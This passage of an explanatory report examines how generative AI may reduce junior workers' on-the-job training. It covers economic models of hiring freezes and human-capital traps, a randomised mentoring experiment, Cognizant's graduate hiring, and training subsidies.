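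This is awkward for the argument about lost training. In this model, firms need fewer juniors because juniors learn *faster*.

### The hiring freeze and the lost cohort

The long-run ratio doesn't show what happens on the way there. In another of Friebel and colleagues' simulations, AI raises a senior's output by 73 percent and a junior's by only 2 percent. Putting their figures into the flow equation gives these numbers of staff:

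| Period | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 43 | 41 |
| 1 | 1 | 41 |
| 2 | 40 | 24 |
| 3 | 26 | 30 |
| 4 | 31 | 28 |
| Long run | 30 | 29 |

When the AI arrives, the 41 seniors can do almost all the work, so the firm hires no juniors. Half of the 43 juniors have left and most of the others have qualified, but four or five remain. The firm has work for only one, so it dismisses a few.

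Then about two-fifths of the seniors leave, as they do in every period, and hardly anyone is ready to replace them. By period 2 the firm has fewer seniors than it needs in the long run, so it hires 40 juniors to do the remaining work. Friebel and colleagues call the people who looked for a first job during the freeze a "lost cohort". Those who start looking one period later find plenty of openings because the freeze created a shortage.

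The swings are this large because AI helps seniors much more than juniors and because so many people leave in each period. A period must therefore represent several years. If AI instead raises juniors' output by 35 percent and seniors' by 4 percent, the number of juniors falls from 43 to 30 and then climbs smoothly to 36. But if juniors learn quickly enough, firms alternate forever between hiring no juniors and hiring many.

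The firms in the model freeze junior hiring even though they foresee the later shortage of seniors. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, has argued that a sensible firm would keep hiring to avoid such a shortage, and called the idea of firing juniors because of AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard". In the basic version of the model, firms can recruit seniors whom other firms have trained. In a second version, seniors promoted from within know the firm and produce more than outsiders, so each firm relies on its own juniors. It still doesn't hire more juniors than it has work for, because the future benefit of a spare junior is worth less than her wage today. The later shortage reduces the firm's profit somewhat, but AI leaves it better off overall.

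Real employers may not foresee much of this. In a March 2026 McKinsey survey of about 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders, nearly three times as many expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected it to decrease hiring. Yet a third of employers said AI had already reduced the basic tasks juniors learn from, so an employer can plan to hire more juniors and still train them badly.

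Friebel and colleagues also looked for freezes in job advertisements on American companies' own websites. Since late 2022, more technology and finance firms have gone a whole quarter without advertising a junior post, or have cut such advertisements to a fifth or less of their usual number. Firms in both industries have also advertised fewer junior posts for each senior one. These changes could mean that juniors are learning faster, or they could be the first stage of a freeze that will later reverse. The drop in junior posts relative to senior ones also fits poorly with the New York Fed economists' finding that junior and senior advertisements moved together within exposed occupations. Friebel and colleagues found no rebound in their data, which end in 2025.

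### When training is nobody's responsibility

In *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) describe a different reason firms may automate too much. In their model, juniors learn by doing tasks, so they learn less when AI does more of them. But managers also use AI to create new kinds of work, which gives juniors more to learn from.

If there is enough to learn on the job, the same technology can lead to two outcomes. In the good one, skilled managers create plenty of new work, and juniors learn quickly by doing it and become skilled managers themselves. Cheaper AI speeds this up. In the bad one, firms automate so much that juniors learn little, which leaves fewer skilled managers to create new work. Cheaper AI makes this worse until learning on the job stops completely, a state Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap".

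No single firm can prevent the trap. What juniors learn is useful across the industry, and each firm is too small to affect how much they learn over a career. The trap might also be hard to notice, because firms' profits are about the same in both outcomes and juniors' wages can be higher in the bad one. But workers in the bad outcome earn less over their lives because they never build up the skill.

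*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) applies a similar idea to knowledge that a community shares. Good decisions need both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor, who needs to know how shares differ from government bonds and how much risk she can bear. People who study a problem usually learn both kinds of knowledge, and some of the general knowledge reaches other people.

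When an AI agent gives a worker good advice about her own case, she has much less reason to study. She makes better decisions today but adds less to the general knowledge that both people and AI systems draw on. In the model, if the advice is accurate enough and people cut their own effort sharply in response, that knowledge eventually disappears. Moderately accurate advice can therefore leave people better off in the long run than very accurate advice. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

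Something similar could happen in an office. If an agent worked out from old files that Leeds closes its books early, and corrected the total without telling the insurance analyst, she would have the right number. But she wouldn't learn about the early close, so she couldn't explain it to next year's analyst.

Acemoglu and colleagues cite research on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, as evidence that people already contribute less. Activity there has fallen as people have turned to AI for the same help. This shows that people share less on one public site, but not that they know less.

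The complete collapse also depends on strong assumptions. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that it happens only if people sharply reduce their effort once AI meets their immediate needs. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations in the model don't overlap, so it leaves out older people who could pass on what they know. In an office they do overlap, and the analyst's neighbour still knows about Leeds even if she has stopped studying the problem. But he can pass that knowledge on only if they talk, so the outcome still depends on whether AI has replaced those conversations. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves find that some general knowledge survives if AI systems can generate useful data without people.

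### What the models imply for jobs

| Model | Getting a first job | Keeping a job | Moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garicano and Rayo | Harder if training stops paying the expert | Not covered | Faster for novices who still get trained |
| Ide | As many jobs, but fewer with the best experts | Novices all stay employed | More people run their own projects, with less skill than they would have had |
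| Friebel and colleagues | Very hard in a freeze, easier afterwards | Some juniors may lose their jobs when a freeze begins | Good prospects for the few juniors hired in a freeze, because seniors are scarce later |
| Afrouzi and colleagues | Everyone has work | Everyone has work | Juniors in the trap stop gaining the skill that managers need |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

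Ide's model comes closest to the fourth premise. In it, experts outside the top group have no novices and produce nothing, so a novice who learned from a weaker expert is more likely to end up among them. Yet when each expert needs three novices instead of four, training gets worse but more people have work as experts, because the share of experts who are producing rises from a quarter to a third.

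Job security depends partly on how a worker compares with her rivals. An employer can easily find someone better than one analyst who missed out on training, but if a whole generation missed out, employers who need experienced people have to choose among workers with the same gap. Those workers would still be at a disadvantage against older colleagues until those colleagues retire, and against AI for as long as it keeps improving.

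### What a bad start does to a career

There is evidence from before generative AI that a poor first job can hold people back for years. In one of three studies Ide describes, Paul Oyer found that economists who finished their doctorates when universities were hiring few people started at lower-ranked institutions, and that this had a lasting effect on how much research they produced. People can't easily choose the job market they graduate into, so the difference probably came from the first job and not from their ability.

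Jaime Arellano-Bover found that people who left education in a weak labour market had lower skills as adults, even though they had stayed in education longer. He links the lower skills to firm size, because young workers' skills grow faster at large firms. In a later study of Spanish records, he found that people who happened to enter the market when large employers were hiring earned more for years afterwards, partly, it seems, because they had learned more at those firms.

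The firms that have cut junior hiring after adopting AI are much larger than average. If large firms generally train beginners best, young people are losing some of the most useful places to start, even if they find work elsewhere. That would make Ide's worry about who learns from whom more plausible, though nobody has yet followed these workers to see what they learned.

The studies also suggest that the lost cohort might not catch up. When hiring resumes in Friebel and colleagues' model, the firm needs juniors, and it could choose new graduates over people who have spent several years in other work. The model does not specify which group the firm would prefer.

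But these studies measured skills, pay and research, and Ide mentions no effect on dismissals in the summary, so they are better evidence about career advancement than about job security. A weak labour market also affects only some cohorts, who then compete with better-trained people a few years older or younger. If AI reduced training for every cohort from now on, those workers would not be overtaken by better-trained younger people.

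### If AI can teach or replace the experts

In Ide's main model, novices can learn only from human experts, but Ide accepts that AI could also spread expertise by giving novices many examples and guidance on request. In trials so far, AI has taught some learners and left others less able to work without it. If it becomes a reliably good teacher, a shortage of jobs alongside the best experts will matter less. But by Friebel and colleagues' formula, faster learning also means a firm needs fewer juniors for each senior, so good AI teaching could help juniors who have jobs while reducing how many are hired.

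The models also depend on firms continuing to need senior people. Garicano considers what happens if AI reaches expert level. If it only advises, beginners can do nearly expert work and long experience loses much of its value. If it works by itself, it replaces experts too, and firms keep only a few people for problems it can't solve. In both cases, a junior who misses training loses less than the argument implies, because the training would not have protected her job for long.

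In September 2025, Garicano judged that generative AI was still mostly at the basic level. Models have become much more capable since, so it is less safe to assume that employers will still need senior workers.

Lost training can make today's juniors insecure later only if AI can do their work now but still can't do senior work by the time they would have qualified. In Ide's illustration, which uses different figures from the example above, output takes three periods to fall below its old path. Judging by the discount rate, each period is about ten years, so this would take around thirty years, and it is hard to be confident that firms will need human experts in the same way for that long. The shortage of seniors that Friebel and colleagues describe could come much sooner, because it would only take enough of today's seniors leaving before AI can replace them.

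## What could keep junior staff learning and supported

Some ways of helping junior staff are so cheap that a firm could try them without knowing how long it will need experienced people. In 2019, for example, an American company gave new sales agents a mentor for four weeks. For each agent, the mentoring cost about $760 and brought in about $4,200 in extra revenue within six months. Hiring and training more graduates costs far more and takes years to pay off.

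Few of the possible measures have evidence behind them from workplaces that use generative AI.

| Measure | Aim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory mentoring | Contact with colleagues | Randomised trial, before generative AI |
| Scheduled meetings to exchange know-how | Contact with colleagues | Randomised trial, before generative AI |
| AI use that colleagues can see | Contact with colleagues | Experiment with imaginary tasks |
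| AI tools that give hints or make users explain the answer | Learning | Trials with students and novice programmers |
| Trying a task before seeing the AI's version | Learning | Proposal |
| Checking AI output under supervision | Learning | Proposal |
| Larger graduate intakes | Hiring | Some firms are doing it, with no comparison group |
| Subsidies and apprenticeships | Hiring | Untested as a response to AI |

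### Mentors for people who don't want them

Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2021), who had paired up call-centre agents in 2017, ran the mentoring experiment in 2019 to find out whether a firm should let new staff decide for themselves if they need a mentor. They reported it in *Should Workplace Programs be Voluntary or Mandatory?* The published version, *Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?*, covers 591 new sales agents, who were about 23 years old on average and started in 52 groups.

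In some groups, the agents had no say, and the researchers randomly assigned mentors to 127 of the 264. In the other groups, agents could decline a mentor, and 55 of the 327 did. The researchers then randomly assigned mentors to 155 of the remaining 272. The mentors were successful agents with no authority over the newcomers. Each pair was supposed to meet for half an hour a week for four weeks and fill in a worksheet.

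Among agents who had no say in whether they got a mentor, those with one brought in 19 percent more revenue a day over their first two months than those without. About 45 percent of that gain lasted through their first six months. Among agents who had volunteered for mentoring, having a mentor made no detectable difference.

The agents who turned down a mentor were the weakest sellers, bringing in about 30 percent less a day than agents who volunteered for a mentor but didn't get one. To estimate what a mentor would have done for them, the researchers looked for similar agents in the groups that weren't given a choice. In those groups, the agents most likely to have opted out gained the most from having a mentor.

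This accounts for only about a third of the difference between the two versions of the programme. Newcomers may also take mentoring more seriously when it is compulsory. Those in the compulsory programme were more likely to meet their mentors, and even those who would probably have volunteered gained more than the actual volunteers did. But the 2021 version of the study found no sign of this, so the evidence that compulsory mentoring worked better is stronger than the evidence for why it did.

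The published study found that mentored agents sold more and earned more commission, but weren't measurably more likely to stay at the firm.

Nobody has repeated the experiment with agents who have an AI tool. The customer-support tool also helped the weakest agents most, so a mentor might add less for someone who already has such a tool. But a mentor can introduce a newcomer to people like Priya in finance. Christopher Stanton, one of the researchers, argues in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Why Your Mentoring Program Should Be Mandatory* (2022) that arranged contact matters even more in hybrid workplaces, where people meet less by chance. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it because everyone worked on site.

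A firm also needs enough mentors. Another 217 new agents joined in groups that couldn't take part, largely because there were too few mentors.

### Making colleagues easier to ask

A firm can also make it less awkward to ask for help, as the worksheet meetings did in the 2017 experiment. For example, the insurance company could have the analyst and her neighbour go through one branch's figures together every Monday, even if a tool has already cleaned them.

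It could also make her neighbour the official person to ask about branches. Chow and colleagues cite research suggesting that giving someone a formal helping role lets others know that person has the expertise and is available, which affects whom they ask for help.

Shared AI workspaces are a more doubtful remedy. In the experiment with imaginary tasks, people were more willing to ask a colleague who could see their exchange with the AI. But Chow and colleagues also cite an early study in which employees sought help sooner when they could do so anonymously. An anxious junior who avoids asking colleagues may use an AI tool because nobody can see her questions. If her whole team could read them, she might stop asking the tool too. Letting her choose which exchanges to share would avoid this, though nobody has tested it.

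Training people to use AI doesn't seem to be enough. In the same experiment, people whose employers provided AI training or encouraged AI use were no more or less willing to ask colleagues for help.

### Does checking teach what doing taught?

An employer can set an AI tool to give hints before it answers, or to make users explain its answer before they accept it. The trials with Bastani's students and with novice programmers suggest this protects learning, but an analyst with a deadline can open another chatbot that just gives her the answer.

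The CHRO Association, a group for senior human-resources executives, passes on a McKinsey proposal that junior workers first try a task themselves, then compare their version with the AI's and discuss the differences with someone senior. This makes them think before they see an answer, which seemed to matter in the trials. Their managers have to accept that the work will take longer than if the tool did it.

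The association also suggests tracking the gap between a worker's output and the AI's, on the theory that a smaller gap means better judgement. But this could reward workers for repeating the AI's mistakes. When Leeds shows no claims for the end of March, an analyst who assumes the data is missing might match the tool exactly, and so score better than one who finds out the real reason, which is that the branch closes its books early.

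Another proposal is to have juniors check AI's work instead of doing the work themselves. In *Will AI make it harder for young workers to learn* (Goh, 2026), the recruiter Michelle Koh welcomes a version of this, in which juniors learn to question and improve what AI produces and face difficult decisions earlier. She thinks the bottom rung of the career ladder still exists but is now higher. Zachary Wang, who co-founded an AI start-up, tells Goh that operating a tool is only fluency, and that expertise means knowing when the tool is wrong. Juniors therefore need expertise to check AI's work well, and they used to gain it largely by doing the work themselves.

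Checking could still be a good place to start, since the apprentice tailors also began with nearly finished garments. They went on to sew and cut, but a junior who only checks may never do the harder parts herself.

She may also see too few mistakes. Suppose she used to clean the weekly claims file herself and made one error each time, so her neighbour corrected her about fifty times a year. If the tool gets only one file in fifty wrong, she will see about one error a year, and she might miss it. The company could put known errors into practice files and have her neighbour go through the ones she missed. That would give her more practice, but it would take up the neighbour's time, which the company may have bought the tool to save.

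No published trial seems to have compared juniors who check AI output with juniors who do the work themselves. Until one does, an employer that replaces all junior work with checking would be taking a risk.

### A company that hires more graduates

Mentors and better tools help only juniors who have been hired. Cognizant, an American IT services company with a large workforce in India, has increased its graduate hiring. It planned to hire 20,000 graduates in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, according to The Week's *Cognizant to hire 20,000 freshers in 2025* (2025). CIOL reports that it did, and that by early 2026 about 16,000 of the graduates were working on client projects while the other 4,000 were still in training.

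Cognizant aimed to hire 24,000 to 25,000 graduates in 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Cognizant Plans To Hire 25,000 Freshers In 2026*. Hiring seems to have started slowly. In July, Cognizant (2026) said it had hired about 27,000 graduates since the start of 2025, which implies only about 7,000 in the first half of 2026. More may have joined after finishing their degrees in the summer.

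Only 1,500 of the year's graduates were to work in the United States. *Cognizant AI research puts $4.5tn on US job exposure* (Stan, 2026) compares that small number with Cognizant's own estimate that AI could take on $4.5 trillion worth of the work Americans now do for pay.

Ravi Kumar S, Cognizant's chief executive, expects AI to let beginners do work that used to need more expertise, so he wants a "broader pyramid" with more juniors at the bottom, according to NewsDrum's *Cognizant to hire about 25,000 freshers in 2026*. Outlook Business' *Cognizant to Hire 20,000 Freshers in 2025 After Q1 Earnings Beat Estimates* reports that the company told analysts hiring juniors also lets it keep a larger "bench" (staff waiting for a client project) at lower cost and mostly offshore.

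Experienced staff may fare worse under this plan. CRN's *Cognizant Sets Aside $270 Million For Layoffs* reports that the company put aside money for layoffs in 2026. Cognizant didn't say how many jobs it would cut, but Business Today's *Cognizant to cut over 4,000 jobs* (2026) suggests that the cuts could fall mainly on mid-level roles. If so, Cognizant is doing the opposite of what the argument about junior workers predicts.

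New graduates could have fewer people to learn from. UNLEASH (2026) reports that Cognizant wants its managers to become "player-coaches", who both do client work and coach their teams. It is too early to know whether the managers will have time for both.

Cognizant's hiring shows that a large employer can use AI heavily and still want more beginners. It doesn't show that AI was the reason, because nobody knows how many graduates the company would have hired without AI. Cognizant's hiring also isn't typical of the industry. CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026) reports that India's biggest IT firms are hiring far fewer graduates, and that experts there fear a later shortage of experienced workers.

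### Why one firm may train too few people

If such a shortage comes, firms that trained nobody can try to poach the people Cognizant trained. In Becker's competitive market, a firm recovers nothing from general training, but in practice it may keep part of the gain for a while, because other employers can't easily see how good a trainee is and changing jobs takes effort.

gain to the firm = chance she stays × extra output the firm keeps each year × years the skill is useful − cost of training

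In this invented example, training an analyst costs £12,000 and then raises her output by £10,000 a year at any insurer. Her pay rises by £4,000 a year, so her employer keeps £6,000 a year if she stays. The last column shows the combined gain to her and whichever firm employs her.

| | Gain to the firm that trains her | Gain to everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| She is sure to stay, and the skill is useful for four years | £12,000 | £28,000 |
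| Even chance that she leaves once trained; useful for four years | £0 | £28,000 |
| Even chance that she leaves once trained; useful for two years | −£6,000 | £8,000 |

In the last case the firm would be sensible not to train her, even though the training is worth more than it costs. The online retailer whose better-trained engineers left for other firms had much the same problem.

Poaching matters less for knowledge that is useful only inside the firm, such as when Leeds closes its books, and for training that pays for itself quickly, such as the four weeks of mentoring. Some people who leave also come back. Cognizant says more than 16,000 of its current staff left for other employers and later returned.

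Employers have reason to be cautious about training beginners even if competitors don't poach them. A beginner's work now covers less of the cost of her training, and nobody knows which skills will still be useful in four years. Kathy Diaz, Cognizant's chief people officer, told UNLEASH that there is "fog right now in our industry" and that the company is trying to describe future roles even if it doesn't get them completely right.

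A firm in that position may prefer to wait. If the skill turns out to be useless, the firm has saved £12,000. Otherwise, it can train somebody next year or hire someone experienced. A new graduate can't put off starting work so easily, and if every firm waits, there will be fewer experienced people to hire.

### Who else could pay

A government could close the gap with a subsidy. In the example, £6,000 would be enough for the firm to break even in the worst case. But some of the money would go to employers who would have trained somebody anyway. If ten employers each claim £6,000 and eight of them would have taken on a trainee without it, the public spends £60,000 to get two extra trainees, or £30,000 each.

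Subsidising only juniors beyond last year's number would cost less, but it would favour firms that had just cut their intake, because they could collect the subsidy for hiring back to their previous level.

A hiring subsidy doesn't guarantee that juniors learn, because an employer could take the money and give them only routine work that teaches them little. Apprenticeships address this by attaching training to the job. Cognizant sponsors registered apprenticeships with the US Department of Labor, in which beginners earn a wage while receiving structured training, mentoring, coaching and technical instruction.

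An apprenticeship certificate that other employers recognise makes the apprentice easier to poach, so her employer has less reason to pay for the apprenticeship. But the certificate also protects her, because losing her job would do her less harm.
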